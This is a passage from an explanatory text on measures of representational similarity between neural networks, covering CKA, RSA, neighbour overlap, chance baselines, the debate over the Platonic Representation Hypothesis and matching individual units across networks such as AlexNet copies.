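CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

This formula gives the cosine of that angle without the need to write out the tables. A score of 1 means the tables are identical apart from scale. Rotations, reflections and uniform scaling do not change the CKA score, but stretching one direction more than another does.

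Procrustes distance fits one arrangement of points on top of the other. After scaling both to the same size, so that ‖X‖ = ‖Y‖ = 1, it finds the rotation or reflection Q that brings them closest and measures what is left over:

Procrustes distance = smallest value of ‖X − YQ‖

If the layers differ in width, we add columns of zeros to the narrower one. A perfect match gives 0, and larger values mean a worse fit. Procrustes distance is unaffected by the same changes as CKA. It also satisfies the triangle inequality, so if network A is very close to B and B is very close to C, then A can't be far from C. This makes it suitable for grouping many networks.

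Neighbour overlap ignores much more of the geometry. For each stimulus, the experimenter lists its k nearest neighbours in each network and counts how many appear in both lists:

Neighbour overlap = average over stimuli of (number of shared neighbours / k)

Neighbour overlap stays the same as long as each stimulus keeps the same nearest neighbours, even if whole clusters move. Two networks could therefore have a perfect overlap, with the same shades of red closest to each other, but place the reds at quite different distances from the blues. Some researchers instead divide the number of shared neighbours by the number of stimuli that appear in either list, a version included in the benchmark *ReSi* (2024). If two lists of ten share five stimuli, the overlap is 50 per cent when divided by the length of one list and 33 per cent in this version. *RL's Razor* (2025) describes a hybrid that applies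 CKA only to pairs of stimuli that are close neighbours in both networks.

The table applies all five measures to the single-unit versions of networks A, B and C.

| Measure | Ignores rotation and uniform scaling? | Ignores any invertible linear map? | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA, straight-line distances | Yes | No | 1 | 0.14 |
| CCA | Yes | Yes | 1 | 0.72 |
| CKA | Yes | No | 1 | 0.72 |
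| Procrustes distance (0 is a perfect match) | Yes | No | 0 | 0.55 |
| Neighbour overlap, one neighbour | Yes | No | 1 | 0.67 |

RSA and CKA give very different scores for networks A and C. Stimuli near the average have small inner products, so they hardly affect CKA. Orange lies near the middle in both networks, and red and blue lie at opposite ends, so CKA mostly reflects the agreement about red and blue. CCA gives the same score as CKA here only because each network has a single unit, which can be stretched only by changing the overall scale, and CKA ignores overall scale too.

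The gap usually narrows with more stimuli. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) treats CKA and a centred form of RSA as equivalent. In *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025), a study of how people's brains respond to scenes, RSA and CKA scores had a correlation of 0.91 across brain regions. CKA still gave relatively higher scores to one object-sensitive region and lower scores to early visual areas, perhaps because it depends more on a few dominant directions.

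Kornblith and colleagues compared the measures on a case with a known answer. They trained ten image networks of the same design from different random weights. For each layer of one network, they used each measure to find the most similar layer in another, which should be the layer at the same depth. CKA picked the correct layer 99.3 per cent of the time, linear regression 45.4 per cent, and the best version of CCA or SVCCA 15.1 per cent; guessing would be right about one time in nine. In transformers, whose layers all have the same width, every measure did reasonably well. The test is good evidence that CKA can detect a real correspondence between layers, but a measure could pass it without identifying which features the layers share.

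### Different features, same distances

In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) studied how two systems that respond to different features can get a high similarity score. If the round objects in a set of pictures are mostly red or orange and the long ones mostly green, a network that encodes only colour and a network that encodes only shape would produce similar tables of distances. This kind of confound is more demanding than usual, because each colour must go with a shape and similar colours must also go with similar shapes.

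The simplest example from Dujmović and colleagues uses points on a plane as stimuli. In one system, the similarity of two stimuli depends on the distance between their points, and in the other it depends on the angle between them as seen from the origin. When the stimuli formed two groups, around (1, 8) and (8, 1), the groups were far apart and also lay in different directions, so the two systems' tables of pairwise similarities were highly correlated. When the groups were around (1, 1) and (8, 8), they were far apart but lay in the same direction, and the correlation was low, even though neither system had changed. Dujmović and colleagues call the misleading agreement a mimic effect, and the way the correlation depends on the choice of stimuli a modulation effect.

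They then looked for the same effects in VGG-16, a convolutional network. They trained one copy to sort ordinary photographs into ten categories, such as cats and ships. They trained other copies on photographs with one added pixel, whose position gave away the category. These copies were almost perfect when the pixel was present and near chance without it, so they had learned little else about the objects. In one version, the experimenters placed the pixels so that categories far apart in the ordinary network also had pixels far apart. On pictures with the pixel, this network's RSA score with the ordinary one was about as high as the score between two ordinary networks. The score was much lower when they placed the pixels without regard to those distances. It was also low for every pixel-trained network on pictures without the pixel.

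One fair objection is that nobody would meet such carefully placed pixels in practice. It also applies to the macaque experiment described earlier, in which the experimenters fitted the positions of the added markers to the monkeys' responses. Dujmović and colleagues therefore ran another experiment in which they placed the pixels using only the hierarchy of the categories, without any brain data. They put the pixels for people and animals near one another and far from those for inanimate objects, and within the living things they put the pixels for faces nearer to each other than to those for bodies. The resulting networks matched recordings from human inferior temporal cortex as well as an ordinarily trained network did, while networks with randomly placed pixels matched them less well.

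This makes the problem more plausible in ordinary picture sets. In outline, colour and texture, cats and dogs resemble each other more than either resembles a ship, so a system that used any one of these features might reproduce the same broad tree. This doesn't show that published similarities between networks and brains arise this way. Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that they have not found a particular confound behind an existing result, and that finding one would be hard because natural photographs have so many features.

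### When one feature takes up most of the variance

A score can also mislead when both networks encode the same features. The measures give more weight to features that move the activations further, whether or not the network depends on them more. Suppose a network encodes colour as +3 for red and −3 for green along one direction, and shape as +1 for circles and −1 for squares along a perpendicular direction. Both properties can be decoded without error, but colour accounts for 90 per cent of the variance, the average squared distance of the vectors from their mean. The table compares this network with three others on the four coloured shapes.

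| The other network encodes | RSA | CKA | CCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Shape only | −0.44 | 0.11 | 1 |
| Both, with shape as ±3 and colour as ±1 | −0.38 | 0.22 | 1 |

Under RSA and CKA, the network is almost identical to one that has no information about shape, and very different from the network in the last row, even though it and the last-row network encode exactly the same properties. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves more generally that an exact match between two representations in a weaker sense does not guarantee a high raw CKA score. Rescaling or duplicating a feature changes how much it counts toward the score.

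Real networks develop such imbalances without being designed to. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to report two independent properties of a string of 32 binary digits. The easy property was the value of one particular digit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other digits was odd or even. The networks learned both perfectly and reported them correctly on new strings. Yet in the layer just before the output, the easy property explained more than half of the variance and the hard one only about 5 per cent, according to *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), which reviews the experiments. This happened even though both properties were read from that layer in the same way, by a simple linear readout.

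The order of learning explains part of the gap. Networks learn the easy property almost at once, and its share of the variance keeps growing long after they have learned it, especially while they are learning the hard one. When the researchers taught the hard property first, the gap narrowed but did not close. A network can also compute a hard property in several ways. To detect that exactly one of two digits is 1, it can check for "either, but not both", or for "the first without the second, or the second without the first". These methods produce different patterns in the intermediate activations. When the researchers taught the hard property first and also counted every pattern relevant to it, the gap disappeared. How often a property occurs also affects its share of the variance. A property present in 10 per cent of the examples took up less variance than an equally difficult one present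 in half of them.

Lampinen and colleagues found similar imbalances between colour and shape in image networks trained to name the colour, shape and texture of a single object. In ordinary convolutional networks, colour explained much more variance than shape in the layer that pools information from across the image. In ResNets, which have extra connections that let signals skip layers, the reverse was true, even though both kinds of network learned colour fastest. With three objects in each picture and simpler labels, colour and texture explained more variance than shape in both kinds. So an ordinary convolutional network and a ResNet that can both name colour and shape might still get a low similarity score, because colour explains more of the variance in one and shape explains more in the other.

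The effect on RSA can reverse the expected ranking. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) found that a network trained on an easy and a hard property closely resembled one trained to rely on the easy property. In the 2024 experiments, networks that had learned the same two hard properties were less similar to each other than to networks that had learned only easy ones. Cosine distance, which is less directly tied to variance, gave similar results.

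The hard property was important to the network despite its low variance. Adding a vector along its direction changed the network's answer about that property, and only an extremely large vector also changed the answer about the easy property. Changing the answer about the hard property took a smaller vector than changing the answer about the easy one.

Two networks can perform the same task and still have a low similarity score. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) compared recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves at each step, trained on the same tasks. Their SVCCA and CKA scores still fell into groups according to architecture. Lampinen and colleagues use homomorphic encryption as an extreme case. It allows a computer to calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them, so every step of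 an orderly calculation takes place on what looks like noise. There is no reason to expect ordinary training to produce anything similar, but the example proves that a system can compute with a concept that no simple comparison would find.

A different formula can't easily remove the problem. CCA gave 1 in every row of the table above because it ignores the size of each direction, but that also means it would give noise as much weight as colour. This matters because most directions in a layer may not affect the final answer, as in the simple network with two binary outputs, where all but two are irrelevant.

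### What defenders of these measures reply

Defenders of RSA say the method is meant to discard detail. Lin and Kriegeskorte (2024) explain in *The topology and geometry of neural representations* that a table of distances records how easily the stimuli can be told apart, but not which neuron does what. That is useful when two brains carry the same information in different cells. Dujmović and colleagues accept ignoring individual neurons, but they object that the method also loses which features produce the distances, which is often what researchers want to know.

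A follower of Churchland could go further and deny that the high scores were misleading. On this view, a representation is just its place in a pattern of distances, so the network with the specially placed pixels did represent the categories in the same way as the ordinary network. Dujmović and colleagues answer that the same two systems can match on one set of stimuli and not on another, so even if this view is right, we can't infer a general similarity from one score. The follower can reply that the proper comparison covers everything the two systems can represent. That seems right in principle, but no experiment can include every stimulus, so what we can conclude from a score still depends on the stimuli chosen.

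The reply to the objection about variance bias is stronger. Lampinen and colleagues themselves point out that a network trained on both properties resembles the network trained on the easy one because the two do share a computation. The size of a feature can also affect how it is used later. In the 2024 study, new classifiers trained on a network's activations relied more on the easy property when either property could predict the label well. A high score is thus good evidence that two networks share their largest features on the stimuli tested, but weak evidence about their other features. If separately trained networks often score highly, they may have reached the same solution because few solutions work well, or they may share only the features that are easiest to learn.

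Improving the stimuli helps more than improving the formulas. To compare how two networks represent colour, an experimenter can vary hue, brightness and shape independently, so that each has its own pattern of distances. Dujmović and colleagues recommend such controlled experiments, along with a wider range of picture sets and stimuli for which rival explanations predict different results. They also see less difficulty in a more modest use of RSA, in which the researcher starts with a definite hypothesis, such as that brightness alone determines the distances, works out the table it predicts, and tests the data against that table.

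The experimenter can compare the networks one property at a time, so that a large colour component doesn't hide a smaller one for shape. Averaging each colour's vectors over all the shapes gives a table for colour alone, and averaging each shape's vectors over all the colours gives one for shape. This works only for properties the experimenter has thought of. Lampinen and colleagues argue that interventions have the same limitation, because researchers usually choose what to intervene on using methods that favour high-variance features. They suggest starting from behaviour instead, by listing everything the system can do across varied situations and checking whether the features found so far account for all of it. For example, if a network can name shapes but every large component in its activations concerns colour, the description is incomplete.

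Using several measures makes sense if they ignore different things. RSA and CKA ignore similar things, so agreement between them adds little. A high CKA score with low neighbour overlap, however, suggests that two networks share broad categories but not the finer distinctions within them. Every score also needs a baseline, since even unrelated networks rarely score zero.

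## Do networks trained separately arrange things in the same way?

Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020), in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, trained ten copies of a convolutional network that differed only in their random starting weights, the smallest difference that separately trained networks can have. Each copy learned to sort the small photographs in CIFAR-10 into ten categories, such as birds and lorries, and got between 84.4 and 85.9 per cent of new photographs right. The researchers then showed every copy the same 1,000 photographs and compared the copies layer by layer with RSA. They squared the correlation between two copies' tables of distances, which gives the share of variance that the tables have in common.

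Copies of a network trained from different starting weights agreed closely in the first layer and less in deeper layers. In the last layer they shared only 44 per cent of the variance, a correlation of about 0.66. In a second design, shared variance fell to 71 per cent. According to *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks*, it fell to 62 per cent in one late layer of AlexNet, trained on ImageNet, but was still above 95 per cent in the third layer. Changing the starting weights made about as much difference as training on completely different photographs of the same categories.

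Separately trained networks look more alike on other measures. Using straight-line distances instead of correlations between activations raised the 44 per cent to 74. *On the Internal Representations of Graph Metanetworks* (2025) reports CKA scores between 0.9 and 1 at every layer for ordinary networks that started from different weights. *Visual perception of liquids* also reports very similar activations, measured with CKA, across 100 copies of a network trained to judge liquids as people do.

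The networks arranged categories such as dogs, ships and birds more consistently than they arranged the individual dogs, which may be part of the explanation. When Mehrer and colleagues averaged the activations for each category and compared only the ten averages, the shared variance in the last layer rose from 44 to 88 per cent. Distances between photographs of the same category matched about as poorly across networks as the full table of distances did. CKA depends mostly on the largest directions of variation, which in a late layer of a classifier probably separate the categories.

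This happens because the training task rewards a network for separating dogs from ships, but where it places a particular dog among the dogs doesn't affect its score. Agreement between the copies was highest after the first pass through the training data and fell as their accuracy rose.

Separately trained networks are also free to differ in a way unrelated to categories. Each can stretch a layer's activations differently, because the next layer's weights can undo any stretch. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, studied this in a linear autoencoder, a simple network that compresses its input and reconstructs it using only weighted sums. With plain gradient descent, each run kept a stretch from its starting weights. None of 48 pairs of runs agreed closely on distances, CKA or neighbours at any size of training set, and with unlimited data none of 500 pairs did. Weight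 decay, a common penalty on large weights, removed this freedom, and runs agreed reliably from about 4,000 training examples. Real networks followed the theory only in part. All 96 pairs of image networks trained without weight decay on 250,000 pictures agreed on neighbours, although Shi and colleagues had predicted that they would not do so reliably.

Equal accuracy is therefore poor evidence that two networks have the same representations. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) gives another example, in which 20 pairs of networks with different training histories received the same further training. The two networks in each pair ended about a quarter of a percentage point apart in accuracy on average, but the difference between their internal representations stayed clearly above zero, and they disagreed on 2.7 per cent of individual predictions.

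### A shared model of reality

Copies of one small network can drift apart as they learn, but *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that large networks with different designs and training data are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces", whatever their training task and whether they learn from pictures or text. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. Pictures and sentences correspond to the shadows, and the hypothesis is that networks recover the world that casts them.

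They suggest three causes. Each additional task rules out some of the representations a network could use. Larger networks can represent more functions, so they are more likely to include the best solution if there is one. And training seems to favour simple solutions, which would keep a large network from using its extra capacity on an unusual one. The first cause would reconcile the hypothesis with the CIFAR-10 results, because those networks were trained on a single narrow task, which rules out few representations. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) supports this explanation on a small scale. Networks trained on two tasks had much higher CKA scores with one another than networks trained on one, and networks that differed only in their starting weights also became more alike. Adding a third task made little further difference.

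Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models by neighbour overlap and grouped them by how well they transferred to a range of visual tasks. The most capable models formed a tight group, while the weaker ones varied more. They then compared vision models with language models. Because these can't receive the same input, they gave the vision models 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and the language models the captions, and measured the overlap for ten neighbours. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models. However, the highest score was only 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or real disagreement.

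They also give a mathematical argument for an idealised case. Consider a network that learns to tell whether two observations occurred close together or were picked at random. Under mild conditions, the best it can do is to give observations a and b vectors whose inner product is

inner product = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))] + a constant

Here P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together, and P(a) × P(b) is what that probability would be if they were unrelated. If orange occurs near red four times as often as it would by chance, the first term is log 4, or about 1.4. If every event in the world produced exactly one picture and one description, red and orange would occur together as often in pictures as in text, so a vision network and a language network would arrive at the same table of inner products.

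Real captions don't meet the assumption, because they leave out most of a picture and one caption can fit many pictures. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that alignment is limited by how much information the two inputs share. In their test, longer captions raised the alignment scores.

Later theoretical results are mixed. Cifuentes (2026), in *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, proved that the most compact models of almost the same environment must have almost the same structure for two restricted kinds of model, under some conditions, but need not for the general kind. *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* (2026) concludes that another theorem, meant to prove agreement up to a rotation, doesn't apply to the experiments offered in its support. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*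 (2026) objects on philosophical grounds that the statistics of reality are not themselves a representation, so representations can't converge to them. That counts against the Platonic wording, but networks could still become more like one another.

### What score would unrelated networks get?

An overlap of 0.16 means little unless we know what two unrelated networks would score, which is surprisingly high on some measures. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) worked out where these chance scores come from.

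If two networks are unrelated, each of the other n − 1 stimuli is equally likely to be among a given stimulus's k neighbours, so the expected neighbour overlap is k/(n − 1). With ten neighbours and 1,024 stimuli, this is about 0.01, however many units the networks have.

With CKA, by contrast, the chance score at first grows in proportion to the width of the layer divided by the number of stimuli, then levels off towards 1. This is because random vectors in a very wide layer are nearly at right angles to each other, so each stimulus has a large inner product with itself and a small one with every other stimulus. Any two sets of inner products with this pattern look alike, however the stimuli are paired. The table gives approximate chance scores for random activations and 1,024 stimuli.

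| Units in each layer | Chance CKA | Chance overlap, ten neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 8,192 | 0.89 | 0.01 |

Real layers have lower baselines than this because their units are correlated and the activations vary along fewer directions than there are units. But the baseline still tends to rise with width, and more capable models tend to be wider.

Deeper models are also more likely to get a high score by chance. Nobody knows in advance which layer of a language model corresponds to which layer of a vision model, so researchers usually compare every pair of layers and report the best score. Comparing a 12-layer model with a 40-layer model gives 480 chances to find a high score by luck. In simulations with unrelated random layers, Gröger and colleagues found that the best score was higher for models with 128 layers than for models with two.

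Their remedy is to measure the baseline directly. They shuffle the captions so that each picture is paired with the wrong one, using the same shuffle for every layer, and then repeat the entire analysis, including the search for the best pair of layers. After a few hundred shuffles, they set a threshold that the shuffled scores exceed only about 5 per cent of the time. The calibrated score is

calibrated score = (score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

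or zero if the score is below the threshold. A perfect match still gets 1. Suppose that a small model scores 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50, and a large one scores 0.70 with a threshold of 0.65. Their calibrated scores are 0.20 and 0.14, so the large model's apparent advantage disappears.

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same 1,024 pictures as Huh and colleagues. For each measure, they calculated how strongly the score correlated with the language model's ability.

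| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |

The trend in the global measures weakened a great deal but remained above zero, at 0.45, and the trend in shared neighbours survived. A version of CKA that counts only stimuli lying close together showed no agreement after calibration, so the models had neighbours in common but did not place them at similar distances. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks converge on shared neighbourhoods rather than on a shared overall geometry. This is weaker than the Platonic hypothesis, since two networks with the same geometry would also have the same neighbours.

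Shuffling estimates the score that two unrelated networks would get. Comparing against that score rules out chance, but it doesn't show that training produced the agreement. Two untrained networks of the same design also respond to similar inputs in similar ways, and shuffling removes that similarity too, so the similarity would be mistaken for a result of training. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), language models with random weights had a CKA score of 0.864 with one another, while trained ones scored only 0.612. The paper attributes much of the agreement to shared architecture. Comparing a vision model with a language model is less affected by this problem, because raw pixels and raw words have little in common.

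### Are ten neighbours out of a thousand local?

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, accept that vision and language models share neighbours but doubt that those neighbours are close. In a set of 1,024 assorted pictures, the closest match to a car may be the only other car. Both models will then match the two cars, even if one model groups cars by pose and the other by make. With a million pictures, the vision model can match the car to one in the same pose and the language model can match it to a caption about the same make, so their neighbours differ.

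Koepke and colleagues tested this by adding pictures while keeping the number of neighbours the same. Between DINOv2 and a language model, OpenLLaMA, the overlap for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pictures to 0.008 with 15 million, and the overlap for the single nearest neighbour fell from 0.058 to 0.001. Chance levels also fall as the set grows, so the scores remained far above chance, but Koepke and colleagues reply that identical representations would agree at every level of detail. Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data, either pictures or text, kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 in the same large sets. When the neighbourhood was always the nearest 1 per cent of the set, the overlap between vision and language models stayed stable. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1 per cent, so they interpret the agreement that Gröger and colleagues called local as coarse.

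Whether better language models match vision models more closely also depends on how many neighbours are compared. With a million pictures and ten neighbours, better language models no longer matched DINOv2 more closely, but with the nearest 1 per cent they did. Koepke and colleagues also repeated the original test with 55 language models, many of them released later. When ability was measured by benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, the recent models didn't follow the earlier trend, and using it to predict their alignment was less accurate than guessing their average. On two older measures of language prediction and common sense, the trend partly held. This result should be treated with caution, because *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) found that the trend did continue for newer models when the captions were clean and informative. Both papers find that vision and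 language models agree with each other much less than models of the same kind do.

Better captions didn't close that gap. Koepke and colleagues had an AI model write captions of up to 500 words for photographs from ImageNet, and the agreement between vision and language models stopped rising at 100 to 250 words. Measured with CKA, it reached 83 to 92 per cent of the agreement between two vision models, but with RSA it reached only 51 to 58 per cent. They conclude that pictures and text lead networks to the same broad categories but to different arrangements of the details.

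One of their results fits less well with the idea that vision and language models disagree mainly about details. Within single ImageNet categories, agreement between vision and language models was 77 to 85 per cent of the level between vision models. For the averages of whole categories it was about 84 per cent (0.79, against 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models). If the disagreement were mainly about details, the figure within categories should be clearly lower. Among language models alone, *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) found strong agreement on the overall geometry and weaker agreement about which items are close together, the reverse of the Aristotelian pattern.

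### The same links, different lengths

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) makes a different criticism of Gröger and colleagues. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. If the trend in one measure survives calibration and the trend in the other doesn't, either difference could be responsible.

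To separate the two, they needed a global measure that ignores distances. They chose the minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links that connects all the stimuli with the least total length. In the previous section, network A placed red, orange and blue at 0, 1 and 4, and network C placed them at 0, 3 and 4. In both, the tree links red to orange and orange to blue, so the trees match. But orange's nearest neighbour is red in A and blue in C, and the correlation between the two networks' distances is only 0.14.

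Each of the same 204 pairs of models shared more of the tree than chance would predict, and the overlap generally rose with model size. You and colleagues then gave each shared link less weight the more its length differed between the two models. On a lenient setting, a 10 per cent difference in length reduces a link's weight by 9 per cent, and the scores kept about 85 per cent of their value. On a setting a hundred times stricter, the same difference leaves the link with almost no weight, and the scores fell to 5 or 6 per cent. They acknowledge that some fall was inevitable. The more informative result is that the advantage of larger models also faded as the setting became stricter, for both neighbours and trees. They conclude that models converge on which things are related, both nearby and overall, and much less on how far apart they are.

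### Can all of them be right?

Shi and colleagues think the disagreement comes largely from applying tests of different strength to the same models. They arrange the tests in a lattice, where one test ranks above another if passing it guarantees passing the other. Agreement on all distances is at the top. Agreement on the order of those distances, such as whether red is closer to orange than green is to blue, ranks below it. Shared neighbours and shared trees are lower still, on separate branches because neither guarantees the other. By this ranking, Huh and colleagues claimed convergence in the strongest sense, but their evidence came from tests near the bottom of the lattice.

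Their main objection to the Aristotelian hypothesis concerns the best pair of layers. When Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions and search for the best score again, the search tends to find the layers with the highest chance baseline. These need not be the layers that gave the best real score. The threshold can therefore rise faster than the score as models grow, as in the example with 0.60 and 0.70. Shi and colleagues measured the correlation between CKA and model size in four families of language models:

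| Family | Best layers, before calibration | Best layers, after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The calibrated trend kept its direction in all four families when the layers were fixed in advance, at the middle or the end of each model. The trend in CKA also remained after CKA was corrected to have a chance level of zero. So calibrating the best layers can remove a trend that other reasonable analyses preserve, and the question of global convergence is open again.

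The evidence doesn't settle the question either way, however. Two of the model families had only three sizes, too few for a reliable trend. The results also depend on how the data are prepared. Huh and colleagues had clipped extreme activations before comparing models, and others followed them. When Shi and colleagues left out the clipping, the trends in BLOOMZ at the middle layer went from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap. The second reversal casts doubt on the only result that had remained after calibration.

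They argue, against Koepke and colleagues, that comparing ten neighbours is a finer test in a larger set, so the collapse is at least partly an effect of scale. They measured this effect with sets of 256 to 16,384 pictures. Each doubling of the set reduced the overlap between vision and language models by about a third, and between pairs of vision models by about 14 per cent. Copies of one language model with different starting weights lost less than 1 per cent for each doubling. These measurements seem to support Koepke and colleagues on the substance, because copies of the same model keep nearly all their overlap as the test gets finer, while vision and language models lose most of theirs.

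The reply to You and colleagues is more damaging. A spanning tree always links each stimulus to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88 per cent of those that two models shared. Comparing trees is therefore largely another way of comparing nearest neighbours, which would explain why the two scores had a correlation of 0.97 in the experiments by You and colleagues. The remaining links, which join clusters, matched more often than chance in nearly all pairs of models, but were not shown to match better in larger models.

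Shi and colleagues also found that vision and language models differ in the order of their distances, not just in how they stretch them. After a simple rescaling, allowing any stretch that preserved the order explained almost none of the remaining mismatch. Stretching alone therefore does not explain why the models share neighbours but have unequal distances.

### What does this say about red?

All of these scores are averages over a set of stimuli, and a single concept can have very little influence on them. Suppose that two networks each encode 50 unrelated properties along 50 perpendicular directions, all with the same variance. If colour is the only property they share, their CKA score on a large set of pictures is 1/50, or 0.02. If they share everything except colour, the score is 0.98. A high or low score therefore doesn't show whether two networks represent red in the same way.

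Shared neighbours have the same limitation. The nearest neighbours of a red car are probably other cars, so two networks can share them even if neither responds to the car's colour. The results from Mehrer and colleagues suggest that colour may be especially easy to miss in networks trained to name objects. Those networks arranged the categories similarly but differed in how they arranged the members of each category, and colour often helps distinguish one car or bird from another.

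To establish that two networks arrange colours in the same way, a study would need to find the same distances between all pictures in a set that varied colour independently of everything else. A single rotation, with a change of scale if necessary, would then map one arrangement onto the other, and any direction that separated red from green in the first network would have a counterpart in the second. None of these studies found this level of agreement between vision and language models.

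Tests restricted to colour are more informative. Huh and colleagues derived an arrangement of colours from how often they occur together in CIFAR-10 photographs, and found that it roughly matched arrangements from language models trained on text. The vision-language models that Savietto and colleagues tested also placed 100 hues in nearly the same order. Both studies used colours on their own, so they show agreement about how red relates to orange and blue, but not whether the networks represent the red of a car and the red of a rose in the same way.

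## Which individual features recur from one network to another?

A similarity score for a whole activation space may not show whether two networks share a particular concept, so researchers also compare networks one feature at a time. The simplest candidate for a feature is a single unit. Researchers show two networks the same pictures, record each unit's activation for each picture, and correlate every unit in a layer of one network with every unit in the same layer of the other. As before, differences in scale don't affect the correlation.

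Two networks can have the same geometry without having matching units. Take the two factored networks introduced at the start, whose four points form the same figure turned by 45 degrees. Over the four coloured shapes, their units have these correlations:

| | Second network, unit 1 | Second network, unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First network, unit 1 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| First network, unit 2 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

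RSA with straight-line distances gives these networks a perfect score, but no unit in one has an exact partner in the other. The units match only as a group, because each unit in the second network combines both units in the first. The second network's unit 1 is the sum of the first network's two units, and its unit 2 is the first network's unit 2 minus the first network's unit 1, plus 2. So when a unit has no partner, the other network may lack its feature, or the two networks may divide the same subspace between their units differently.

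An experimenter can match each unit with the most highly correlated unit in the other network, even if several units share the same match. A stricter method pairs all the units one to one so that the sum of the correlations is as high as possible. In the table, this method pairs unit 1 with unit 1 and unit 2 with unit 2.

### Pairing the units of AlexNet

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, tried both methods on four networks closely based on AlexNet. The networks had different random starting weights, but all learned to label ImageNet photographs and ended within 0.2 percentage points of each other in accuracy. In a convolutional layer, the researchers treated each filter as one unit and recorded its activations at every position in the picture. They then looked for units with a partner in another copy at a correlation above 0.5:

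| Convolutional layer | Units with a partner | Units without one |
|---|---|---|
| First | 83% | 17% |
| Second | 63% | 37% |
| Third | 37% | 63% |
| Fourth | 8% | 92% |
| Fifth | 25% | 75% |

The threshold is lenient, because two units with a correlation of 0.5 share only a quarter of their variance. But some pairs were nearly identical, and seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer were also among the best eight under a different measure, based on how much information one unit's activation gives about another's.

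Where the two methods of pairing disagreed, one-to-one pairing often gave a much worse match. Li and colleagues suggest that networks may use different numbers of units for the same feature. If one network has six units for faces and the other has five, one-to-one pairing has to match the sixth with an almost unrelated unit.

Researchers looked for matching groups by predicting each unit in one network from a weighted sum of the units in another, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. In the first layer, each prediction used an average of 4.7 of the 96 available units. The prediction error was 0.235, compared with 0.170 without a penalty and 0.517 with the heaviest one. In the second layer, an average of 2.5 of the 256 units predicted almost as well as all of them. The researchers concluded that some units in these layers recur individually, while others recur only as small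 groups that cover the same subspace.

The evidence on deeper layers is less clear, because even sums of all the units predicted poorly there. In the fourth layer, the error was 0.478 without a penalty but 0.423 with a light one. The map without a penalty could have used the same weights as the other, so it probably did worse because training did not find weights as good. The 92 per cent of units without a partner may therefore belong to matching groups that the method missed.

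Around 2020, researchers reported units for edges, curves and colour contrasts in image classifiers of different designs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces this research to 2014 work that visualised AlexNet's filters and found edge detectors in the early layers. Finding the same detector in several networks shows that some features recur, but it doesn't establish what share of all features do, because researchers are more likely to report units they recognise.

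### Fifty dimensions from each of 162 models

Pairing units is hard when networks have different designs and widths. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by extracting features from each model's table of similarities. The 162 models included convolutional networks and transformers, trained on labels, on captions or on pictures alone. The researchers showed every model the same 22,248 photographs, 12 for each of 1,854 kinds of object, and recorded activity in the layer just before the output.

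They first converted the distance between each two pictures' activation vectors into a similarity:

similarity = exp(−distance² / 2σ²)

The similarity is 1 for identical vectors and approaches 0 as the distance between vectors grows. The constant σ, set separately for each model, determines how quickly the similarity falls.

They then described each picture with 50 non-negative numbers, each giving the picture's value on one dimension. They chose these values so that multiplying two pictures' values dimension by dimension and adding the products gave a result as close as possible to the pictures' similarity. Suppose one dimension represents redness and another roundness, and a tomato has the values (0.7, 0.7), a fire engine (1, 0) and a white ball (0, 1). The tomato then has a similarity of 0.7 to each of the others, and they have a similarity of 0 to each other.

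The ban on negative values largely determines which dimensions the method finds. The similarities alone cannot determine them, because rotating activation space leaves every similarity unchanged. But rotating the 50 dimensions would usually make some values negative, which the method does not allow. The dimensions are patterns in a model's similarities and need not correspond to single units.

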